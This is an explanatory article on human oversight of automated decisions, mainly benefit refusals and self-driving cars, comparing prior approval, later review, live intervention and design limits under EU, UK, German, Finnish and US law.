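# Human oversight of automated decisions: who decides, who reviews and who can stop the machine, in benefits and self-driving cars

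## What human oversight of an automated decision can mean

Human oversight of an automated decision means that a person is involved in something a machine would otherwise decide or do alone. In a benefits office, software may work out who qualifies for sickness pay while a caseworker signs each refusal before the letter goes out. A driverless taxi may carry nobody who can steer, while an employee miles away watches through its cameras. People call both human oversight, but the caseworker and the remote employee do different work, at different moments and with different chances of correcting a mistake.

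The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which preceded the EU's legislation on AI, lists four forms that oversight could take and gives examples of each.

### Four forms of oversight

Under prior approval, the machine's output has no effect until a person has reviewed and validated it. The Commission's example is the rejection of an application for social security benefits, which only a human may decide. Under later review, the machine's decision takes effect at once and a person can re-examine it afterwards. Software may turn down a credit card application, for instance, as long as a person can review the case. Live intervention means that a person watches the system while it runs and can override or stop it. A driverless car, for example, might have a stop button for someone to use if they judge that the car is not driving safely. Design limits are constraints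 that engineers build in beforehand. A driverless car might have to stop operating when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable, or always keep a certain distance from the vehicle in front.

The benefits example is stricter than the form of oversight it illustrates, because it requires a person to make the decision to refuse, not just validate the machine's refusal. A caseworker who opens a file already marked "refuse" starts from the machine's answer. The example covers only refusals, so software could still grant a benefit without human involvement. This protects people from losing income they are entitled to, but does less for someone who is paid by mistake and later has to repay the money.

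The European Commission does not explain why a person should review a benefit refusal before it takes effect when a credit card refusal can be reviewed afterwards. It says only, in general terms, that the type and degree of oversight should depend on the system's intended use and its effects on people and firms. A plausible reason is that waiting for a review does more harm to an applicant without income support, who may miss the rent, than to one without a credit card, who can usually pay some other way.

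The Commission presented the list as open-ended and meant it only for high-risk uses. A use counted as high-risk if it was in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as transport or social security, and was itself likely to cause such risks. Forms of oversight can be combined. For example, a car can have both a stop button and a visibility limit, and a benefits office can require a signature on each refusal and also hear appeals.

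Design limits differ from the other forms because people exercise their judgment before the system runs, and nobody needs to be present when the limit takes effect. It is debatable whether they count as oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Under that definition, a distance rule written into a car's software is a safeguard but not oversight.

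Yet the same paper makes a good case for such limits. It warns that a system with no explicit way to hand over to a person may carry on even when its uncertainty is high, and that operators need more than knowledge of a system's weaknesses. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally after failing to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. For benefits, the EDPS recommends that eligibility software identify cases that do not fit its criteria, such as those where income records contradict what the applicant declared, and pass them to an official. Such a limit determines which cases the person sees, so it does not replace the person.

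### Levels, loops and driving automation

In a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does the work. Over the next few, the computer lists options and then suggests one. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person stops it in time, and at level 7 it does the whole job and then reports what it did. Above that, the reports become optional, and at the highest level the person has no role.

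Prior approval is the same as level 5. Later review resembles level 7, where the person is only told what the computer did, but a reviewer must also be able to undo it, a power the scale doesn't include. The veto period of level 6 has no exact match in the Commission's list. It could work well enough in a benefits office, with refusals going out after a week unless an official objected, but overworked officials would often not respond, and their silence would count as consent.

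Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scheme in 2000. They saw that a system can automate one part of a task heavily and another hardly at all, so they replaced the single ladder with a separate level of automation for each of four functions (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out). Benefits software might automatically fetch tax records and calculate an entitlement, leave the decision to a caseworker, and then automatically make the payment. The caseworker would have full authority over the decision but very little over the figures used to make it.

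Policy documents more often describe oversight in terms of loops. A person in the loop must act before each decision takes effect, while a person on the loop monitors and steps in when needed. "Over the loop" has no settled meaning. Some writers use it for the same monitoring role, others for someone who sets the rules but isn't involved in individual decisions. The image comes from control engineering, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to motors or brakes. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that decision systems have no such circuit, because information arrives from many places, a decision goes out, and nothing routinely returns to where it started. They complain that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures readers without specifying what the person can see, when the person can intervene, or whether intervening changes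 anything. The objection is fair for benefits but weaker for cars, which do have a circuit of sensors, steering and brakes that a driver can be part of.

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, divides driving automation into six levels according to who does the driving and who responds when something goes wrong.

| Level | Name | Who drives | Who responds to a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
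| 0 | No driving automation | The person, with at most warnings or momentary help | The person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The person, with continuous help on either steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed while the person watches the road | The person, at any moment |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, within stated conditions | The person, when the system requests it |
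| 4 | High driving automation | The system, within stated conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system |

From level 3 upwards, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions are called an automated driving system. At levels 4 and 5, the system must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The stated conditions are design limits, so a driverless car that stops operating in fog can still be level 4. Level 2 depends on live human intervention all the time, while level 3 depends on it only after a request, and therefore on how fast someone who has stopped watching the road can start driving again. The levels describe how driving tasks are assigned and do not indicate how safe a car is or whether passengers will find a stop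 button.

### Decision support and automation bias

Much of the software in public offices provides decision support: it recommends, scores or flags, and an official formally decides. A solely automated decision is one made without meaningful human involvement, and European and UK data protection law attaches special rules to it. The line between the two is not always clear. The EDPS points out that software that recommends a refusal has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them. If the official accepts the result because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. It wants organisations to presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on the recommendations, though it does not claim that every system that makes recommendations is an automated decision-maker.

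Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the habit behind quasi-automation. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as when a caseworker signs a mistaken refusal because the screen recommends it. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a driver sees a stationary lorry ahead but does not brake because the car has shown no warning.

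People also let wrong outputs stand for reasons other than automation bias. The EDPS also describes operators who feel unqualified to challenge a complicated calculation, and others who fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. An official with that fear may already have spotted the error, and training in critical thinking will do little to help if the official is afraid of how a manager will react.

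### What became of the list in law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets a general requirement for high-risk systems rather than reproducing the four forms. Article 14 (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both.

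The article then lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

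The words "safe state" go further than the Commission's 2020 example. A car that cuts its engine in the fast lane of a motorway is not in a safe state, even once it has stopped. A safe state is harder to define for benefits software. Halting everything might also halt payments to people who depend on them, so a sensible stop procedure would presumably hold back new refusals and let existing payments continue. Article 14 leaves these decisions to providers and deployers.

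Article 14 also gives overseers powers but mostly doesn't require anyone to use them. It requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even this rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Article 14 has no such rule for benefit refusals, so an office where a caseworker signs every refusal and one where software refuses alone could both comply with it, provided that the overseers have the required powers.

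Benefits software counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into this category. Either it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs a third-party safety assessment under product law, or its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, point 5(a) of that annex covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The reason given in the Act's *Recital 58*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that claimants typically depend on these benefits and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities.

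A system can be high-risk under the AI Act even if a human makes the decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. A system that only flags applications for possible fraud before a case handler takes over is also high-risk, because the flag can itself lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Translation software is exempt, as is a tool that summarises medical reports, provided the case handler reviews the relevant information before deciding. Under data protection law, by contrast, meaningful human involvement takes a decision out of the "solely automated" class. An agency that adds a caseworker may therefore avoid the special rules on solely automated decisions, but its software remains high-risk.

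The Act applies only to software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, and the European Commission accepts that some automated decision-making systems do not meet that definition. A program that only applies fixed rules written by officials may fall outside the Act, although its refusal of a benefit can be just as final. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), an article on workplace AI published on 12 November, still describes them as a draft.

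None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervisory authorities.

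The Act will generally apply to systems already in use before the duties start only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency that introduces a system in mid-2027 and does not significantly change its design can therefore wait until that date, more than ten years after the White Paper.

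Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars. The Act sorts regulated products into two groups, and Section B of its Annex I contains the EU's main regulations on vehicle approval and safety. For high-risk AI in that group, the European Parliament and Council kept only a few of the Act's provisions, mainly on classification, real-world testing and amendments to other laws. The reasoning is that these products already have their own requirements and approval procedures, to which lawmakers will in due course add requirements corresponding to the AI Act's, including human oversight. The "stop" button that the Commission illustrated with a driverless car is now in the AI Act, but vehicle law determines whether a driverless car must have one.

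There are four main views on how much human involvement the law should require. The first is that a person must make certain decisions, above all the refusal of benefits. The second is that automatic decisions are acceptable if a person can review them afterwards. The third is that a person's ability to stop the machine while it runs matters most. The fourth is that institutional oversight, meaning rules, testing, public approval and audit, is preferable to relying on any individual overseer. Their supporters disagree about whether people catch the machine's errors, whether they can step in in time, whether requiring human involvement reduces safety overall, and who is responsible for the result.

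## The case for a person making the decision: refusing benefits

The main reason for having a person decide before income support stops is that people who depend on it often cannot get by while they wait for an appeal. The US Supreme Court addressed this concern in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), holding that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cut off their payments. Recipients had to be allowed to argue their case in person, because many could not do so well in writing, and the official had to give reasons for the decision.

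That ruling protected people who already received a benefit. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require a hearing before disability benefits are cut off, partly because eligibility does not depend on financial need. Treating a cut as worse than a refusal makes some sense because people plan around income they already have, but a first-time applicant with no savings can be just as desperate. The European Commission goes further than the American case law, because its example of a decision that only a human may make is the rejection of an application.

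### What a caseworker can do that software cannot

Benefits software works from answers to fixed questions and records held by other offices, and some facts that matter appear in neither. SNAP, the US food assistance programme, excuses people who miss a work requirement if they had good cause. The federal rules give examples, such as illness or lack of transport, but allow other reasons. No form is likely to have a box for a claimant who left a training course because a violent former partner had enrolled on it, so a person has to hear the claimant's account and decide whether it is good cause.

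The records can also be wrong. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), which argues against such a right, retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake came to light only when one official took the trouble to look into it.

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automatic decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgment. The rule for social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, is looser. It lets an authority automate a decision fully unless there is reason for an official to handle the case, and requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss. This protects people with unusual circumstances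 only if someone notices those circumstances.

A caseworker who has made a decision can also explain which fact settled it, and can change the decision if the claimant shows that the fact is wrong. It is less clear what someone can explain after signing a decision that a machine drafted. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee who agreed would sign the document, while one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. Agreeing would take much less work, and the claimant would receive reasons that the referee had adopted but not worked out.

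Dignity is the broadest argument for a human decision and the hardest to define. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so it is not enough to point out that humans decide badly and assume that machines would do better. Huq replies that "dignity" has too many meanings to settle anything by itself, and cites a survey that found five in the US Supreme Court's opinions alone. For benefits, the most useful meaning is probably that claimants can answer back to somebody with the power to change the result. Under that definition, a caseworker without the time or authority to change anything does little for a claimant's dignity.

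### Machines that may grant but not refuse

Nearly all of these arguments concern refusals, because people who get the benefit they applied for seldom need to ask why. Some rules therefore let a machine approve a claim but not refuse one, which also leaves staff more time for difficult cases.

Renewals of Medicaid, the US health coverage programme for people on low incomes, work partly in this way. A state must first check the data it already holds. If the data confirm that someone still qualifies, the state renews the coverage without contacting them. If not, it must ask the person for more information before it can end the coverage. California has a stricter rule for health insurers. Since January 2025, only a licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary, although software may help to approve it.

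The same idea appears in humanitarian aid, where *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model that ranks households in a queue for human review but may never reject anyone. Nowak has so far trained it only on a synthetic population. When the aid budget is fixed, though, a household near the bottom of the queue gets nothing even if nobody rejects it. The grant-only rule offers more protection in programmes such as SNAP and Medicaid, which cover everyone who qualifies.

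Some awards are also partial refusals. If software awards €80 a month to someone entitled to €200, it has refused them €120, and a rule that treats the award as a grant would let the mistake through. A sensible rule would send a caseworker every award below the amount claimed, as well as every outright refusal.

### Merit staff in the United States

American rules on who may decide eligibility apply to approvals as well as refusals. Under 7 CFR 272.4, the employees who interview SNAP applicants and certify households must belong to the state's merit system, which hires and promotes people on ability rather than political connections. Volunteers and other outsiders may help applicants gather documents but, with a few exceptions, may not certify them. For Medicaid, 42 CFR 431.10 lets the responsible state agency delegate eligibility decisions only to government agencies that maintain merit-based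 personnel standards.

Lawmakers designed these rules to keep patronage and private contractors out of eligibility decisions, long before AI was a concern. In January 2024 the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, told states that they could automate routine tasks but had to leave eligibility decisions to merit staff. Medicaid is more permissive in practice. Many states approve straightforward applications in real time without a caseworker reviewing them. In those cases, the merit rule mainly determines which agency is in charge of the system.

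Merit rules therefore support human decision-making less than they first appear to. They make it harder for a state to hand eligibility decisions to a contractor's software, and they ensure that a public employee is responsible. But they only govern how the state employs that person and don't regulate how carefully the person reads a file.

### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, is the best-known legal basis for a right to a human decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

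A benefit refusal clearly has legal effects, so most disputes will be about whether the decision was "solely" automated. According to Huq, guidance from European data protection authorities puts a decision outside Article 22 if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account. A reviewer's signature alone should not be enough. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that organisations have someone glance at an automated decision for three to five seconds to avoid legal rules. The witness said reviewers need enough time, training and support for their involvement to count as meaningful.

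If all three conditions hold, Article 22 prohibits the decision, whether or not the claimant objects. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the claimant, EU or national law authorises it, or the claimant has given explicit consent.

A benefits agency will normally need a law that authorises automated decisions, because it has no contract with claimants, and people who need the money for food are hardly free to withhold consent. The law must also contain safeguards. The CJEU held that these include sound statistical methods, measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and the claimant's right to obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision. Sickness and disability benefits face a further restriction because health data are a protected category. An automated decision may use them only with explicit consent or under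 a law that serves a substantial public interest, and again only with safeguards.

A parliament can therefore authorise software to refuse benefits on its own, as long as claimants can reach a person afterwards. For benefits, Article 22 of the GDPR is closer to a requirement that legislators approve automation and provide for review than to the right to a human decision it is often described as. It applies to both grants and refusals, since both have legal effects, although one example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The UK has since relaxed its version of the article.

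### When a score is already a decision

The SCHUFA ruling closed an obvious loophole in Article 22. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay loans. After a lender turned down a woman because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only lenders made decisions.

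The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in the person's legal protection, because SCHUFA could explain the score but would have no duty to, while the lender might have the duty but would not have the information. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the conclusion depends on the German court's factual finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. A score that lenders often disregarded might not count as a decision.

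The reasoning could easily apply to a contractor that scores benefit claims for an agency. If caseworkers refuse nearly everyone with a low score, the score may fall under Article 22 even though caseworkers sign the decisions. The ruling is less clear about an agency that calculates its own scores. The question there is again whether staff are meaningfully involved, and a high rate of agreement does not settle it. Caseworkers may agree with a score 97% of the time because they never check it, or because they check it carefully and it is usually right.

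In February 2025 the Court added to this protection in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency whose automated assessment had led a phone company to refuse someone a €10-a-month contract. It ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. However, the explanation need not come from anyone who can change the decision.

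Article 22 may soon change. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could make the same decision. In an explanatory note of April 2026, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the member states' negotiators kept the prohibition but accepted much of the contract change, putting the looser test in the preamble. Member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start once it has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

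The contract test matters a great deal to banks and insurers but should matter much less to benefits agencies, which will still need a law that authorises automatic decisions.

### Huq's objection

Huq thinks the right to a human decision is a mistake even where the stakes are high. Huq argues that machines generally make fewer errors than people on tasks both can do, and that a person who corrects some of the machine's errors will introduce others. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, for instance, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled.

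This is a serious objection, but the evidence comes mostly from bail, sentencing and probation, where officials try to predict what someone will do. Benefit eligibility depends more on facts about the present and recent past, such as who lives in a household and what they earn. A caseworker can check these facts before deciding, for example by asking for a payslip, but a judge cannot check a prediction about future crime in the same way. Caseworkers may not always make these checks.

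Huq also doubts that a human decision is more dignified. A claimant may have to reveal private troubles to a powerful stranger, who decides in a hurry and may simply dislike them. People on welfare already face stigma, and some might prefer a machine. Huq adds that the wish for a human may fade as people get used to automation. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, also raises this possibility. I expect many claimants would welcome a quick approval without an interview, which the grant-only rule allows. Only those whom the software would refuse have to deal with a person, and they have the most to gain from it.

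Huq also rejects human review limited to refusals, partly because the wrong people may appeal. Wealthier and better-informed claimants are more likely to challenge a decision, and officials cannot easily tell an honest account from an invented one. This is a good objection to a system that waits for appeals, but a weaker one to a system that automatically sends every refusal to a caseworker, because claimants don't need to know how to complain. Articulate claimants may still do better once they are talking to someone.

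Mistaken approvals can also do harm. Huq points out that an undeserving recipient may take money that a needy person could have had. That is true of housing assistance, which has limited places. In SNAP or Medicaid, one person's mistaken award does not directly take away another's, so the cost falls mainly on taxpayers.

Huq also argues that benefits law often specifies in advance which facts count, so letting claimants raise new ones has little point. But applying even a rigid rule requires correct facts, and Catherine Taylor's problem was a false record. Other rules, such as SNAP's good-cause exception, deliberately leave open which facts count. Huq accepts that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, which seems to leave at least some decisions under these open rules to people.

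Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. The system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry standards, and audits would find faults that affect many people at once. Huq warns that correcting cases one by one may delay that kind of repair. I think this is the most persuasive part of the article, because an agency that quietly fixes each wrong refusal may never fix the software. Yet a claimant with rent due on Friday cannot wait for an audit. An agency can combine the two approaches if it records every refusal that staff reverse and gives the results to its engineers.

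Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right in Article 22 has failed to ensure accurate decisions and to protect dignity. Adam-Prassl proposes involving people before, after and above the loop instead, with better ways to shape and contest automated decisions. This keeps the aim of human agency but gives up the general demand for a person in the loop. It may suit many decisions, but for subsistence benefits it doesn't solve the problem from *Goldberg* that help arriving after the decision may come too late.

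### One claim through the system

Suppose a benefit is available to single adults with an income below €1,200 a month. A warehouse worker whose job has just ended applies online. The software fetches last month's tax record, which shows an income of €1,350, and calculates that the applicant earns too much. It cannot refuse the application, so it sends the file to a caseworker.

The caseworker phones the applicant, who explains that €300 of the total was holiday pay the employer owed when the job ended. One-off payments like this do not count as income under the benefit rules, but the tax record does not separate them from wages. After checking the final payslip, the caseworker corrects the income to €1,050 and approves the claim. A caseworker who had only five minutes and saw a recommendation to refuse might well have signed the refusal.

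On the same day, the software approves someone with cash earnings that don't appear in any tax record. No one looks at the file. If the agency finds out a year later, it may demand the money back.

Suppose there are 1,000 claims. The software approves 700, including 35 from people who do not qualify, and sends the other 300 to staff. Of those 300 applicants, 60 qualify. Careful reviewers approve 40 of those 60, along with 10 people who do not qualify. Poor reviewers approve only 10 of the 60, along with 25 people who do not qualify. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how Huq's objection depends on the quality of the reviewers.

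| Who handles the 300 likely refusals | Wrong refusals | Wrong grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 60 | 35 | 95 |
| Careful reviewers | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Poor reviewers | 50 | 60 | 110 |

If the reviewers are poor, Huq is right that adding people increases the number of mistakes, because they prevent 10 wrong refusals but cause 25 wrong grants. Someone who thinks a wrong refusal is more than two and a half times as bad as a wrong grant would still want the reviewers.

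The table leaves out waiting time. At 45 minutes a file, 300 reviews take 225 hours, or about six weeks for one full-time caseworker. An eligible applicant at the bottom of the pile has no income throughout, even without an automated refusal. The agency could hire more caseworkers or make provisional payments while people wait, but the payments would leave some applicants in debt if they turned out not to qualify.

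## The case for automatic decisions with human review afterwards

If human review comes after the decision, claimants don't have to wait for a caseworker to get an answer, because staff re-examine only the refusals that claimants dispute. People who don't qualify find out the same day and can look for help elsewhere, and those refused by mistake can challenge the decision immediately.

Reviewing only the decisions that applicants dispute saves a lot of staff time. If software refused 100,000 claims a year, reading every file for 45 minutes would take 75,000 hours, the annual work of about 45 full-time caseworkers. If one applicant in ten asked for a review, the agency could spend three hours on each disputed case, including phoning the applicant and checking the payslips properly, and still use less than half that time.

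Agencies do not always spend the savings this way. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron reports that Florida cut the workforce of its Department of Children and Family Services by 43% after automating public benefits, and that Texas expected to shed 60% of its eligibility workers within two years. Later review needs experienced staff, so an agency that automates in order to dismiss them undermines the best argument for automating.

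The other main attraction is consistency. Two caseworkers may read the same rule differently, while software produces the same decision from the same facts. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists quicker decisions and more consistent use of rules among the potential benefits of automation in its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). It also cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

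Citron favors automation where consistency matters more than discretion, or where human prejudice is a greater danger than automation bias. She considers it unsuitable where an official "may" do something under the rules, or where people can cite circumstances that software cannot anticipate. By that test, software could apply an income limit but not SNAP's good-cause exception.

Agencies can also change the rules to suit the software. Citron describes technology specialists in Massachusetts who talked officials out of benefits policies that would be hard and expensive to automate. Claimants cannot appeal for an exception that officials dropped because it was hard to program.

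### Why contesting a decision may matter more than who made it

Supporters of later review argue that a wrong decision does limited harm if the claimant can get it corrected quickly. A claimant may be better off being able to see which facts the software used and reach someone who can change the result than having a hurried caseworker sign the refusal. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to audits and other system-wide rules. They model it on due process, the American principle that the state must treat people fairly before taking something important from them. Even if an audit shows that a system is right 95% of the time, people who received wrong decisions still need a way to get them corrected.

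Kaminski and Urban look for models in dispute systems that already handle large numbers of cases, including the US law on credit card billing errors. Under that law, a cardholder can withhold a disputed charge while the card company investigates, so the company has a reason to finish. A benefits claimant is usually in the opposite position, because the agency holds the money while the claimant waits.

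To challenge a decision, people also need to know how the software reached it. Citron wants every system to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules applied at each step. In the earlier example, the warehouse worker's tax record showed €1,350 because it included €300 of holiday pay. A letter that gave only "income too high" as the reason might persuade the worker that the refusal was correct, but the mistake would be fairly easy to spot if the letter included the figure, the month and the source.

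The hearing officers who decide appeals may also trust the computer too much. Citron proposes training them about automation bias and making them explain in detail which of the computer's findings they relied on. Finding a fault in the software may take an expert, and US courts weigh the value of extra procedure against its cost. The expense looks excessive when the case concerns one child who has lost Medicaid, so Citron argues that courts should also count the thousands of later errors that the expert's work could prevent.

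A claimant who appeals can supply a payslip or a doctor's letter that the software never had, and the reviewer then has new evidence to check. This is one response to the familiar objection that human review adds mistakes, which the Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* raises.

### The UK: permission with safeguards

The UK used to prohibit solely automated decisions on the same terms as Article 22 of the GDPR. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that prohibition on 5 February 2026 with a general permission and four safeguards. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

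The old approach still applies to sensitive data. Software may use health data to decide a disability claim on its own only if the claimant explicitly consents to all the processing behind the decision, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. An agency will usually have to rely on the decision being required or authorised by law.

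The ICO's March 2026 draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?*, says the reviewer should have the original data, consider any new evidence and have the authority to change the outcome. The organisation must respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex, which is a long time to go without income support. It should also track how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system.

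These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in making the decision. According to the companion draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), meaningful involvement means that a trained person with the authority to change the result considers the relevant data before the decision takes effect. This has to happen in every case, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either. The Act lets ministers override this reading by defining meaningful involvement in regulations, if Parliament approves.

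A claimant can therefore have fewer data protection rights when an official takes part in the decision, even if AI strongly influenced it, as Samiul Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. (This is not the Huq who opposes a right to a human decision.) Samiul Huq would fill the gap with an older duty on public authorities to gather the information they need before deciding, which comes from a 1976 case about grammar schools in Tameside. Under that duty, officials who rely heavily on a recommendation would have to ask whether the system is suitable and reliable.

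Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, which is hard for claimants to prove. Most UK benefit claimants can appeal to a tribunal whoever made the decision, so this matters less to them than to people whose only remedy is a court.

A second gap concerns simple software. Under the ICO's draft, a system that only applies a rule a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, is not making a decision. The draft clearly covers software that profiles people to work out their benefit. A program that compares declared income with a fixed limit is harder to classify, and an agency might argue that the safeguards don't apply to it.

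None of this guidance is final. The consultation closed in May 2026, and Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reported that the ICO intended to publish the final version in the summer. The ICO still described it as forthcoming on 13 November in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising. Courts will have to take a separate statutory code into account, but Mondaq does not expect that code to take effect before 2027.

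### Germany and Finland: limits on what software may decide

Section 31a of Book X of Germany's Social Code limits which benefit claims software may decide, and German law also provides for review afterwards. Refused claimants can use the ordinary objection procedure, normally within a month, and the authority must then reconsider the decision. If they miss the deadline and the decision becomes final, section 44 still generally requires the authority to correct it if a benefit was wrongly withheld, and to pay arrears for up to four years, or one year for basic income support.

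Germany is less strict about what happens before the decision. Ludwigs and Velling, writing about fully automated decisions in general administrative law, note that the 1976 Administrative Procedure Act already contained exceptions to the duties to hear the person first and to give reasons when decisions were made with automatic equipment. These exceptions made sense for printing thousands of identical notices, but a claimant who receives no reasons will struggle to write a useful objection.

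Under a Finnish law in force since 1 May 2023, public bodies may automate a decision only if it does not require individual consideration, according to pension insurer Varma's *Automated decision-making*. Systems already in use had 18 months to comply. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, passes a case to an official whenever the case needs further investigation or individual assessment, and does not use machine learning for automated decisions.

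People must also be able to find out that a machine decided their case. The Finnish Legal Register Centre tells people when it has resolved their case automatically and how to request an administrative review of a negative decision, according to its *Automated decision-making*. Finnish Customs automates part of the review itself. Since January 2024, its software may accept a review request that presents a new claim or new evidence, but only an official may reject the request or decide differently from what the customer asked. A benefits agency could do the same, with software restoring a payment the day someone sends in a missing payslip and a person making any second refusal.

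The Finnish law and the UK safeguards cover nearly opposite kinds of software. Finland permits automation where fixed rules settle the answer, while the UK safeguards apply most clearly where software evaluates people. A simple income test would easily fit within the Finnish law but might fall outside the UK safeguards. The safeguards would cover a statistical score, which the Finnish law would not permit.

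Finland's safeguards still leave much of the checking to claimants. Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko of the University of Helsinki studied the statements submitted while the government was drafting general administrative legislation. According to India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*, they found that digital administration makes individuals responsible for quality control and overlooks the perspective of ordinary citizens. Kela, the Finnish social insurance institution, already uses automated decisions, so some of this checking falls to people claiming income support.

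### How many mistakes appeals correct

If 5,000 of the 100,000 refusals in the earlier example were wrong, 10% of the wrongly refused claimants appealed and 80% of those won, appeals would correct 400 mistakes and leave 4,600 in place. These invented figures make it possible to compare two ways of improving the system.

| Wrongly refused claimants who appeal | Of those, share who win | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes left |
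|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 400 | 4,600 |
| 10% | 100% | 500 | 4,500 |
| 50% | 80% | 2,000 | 3,000 |

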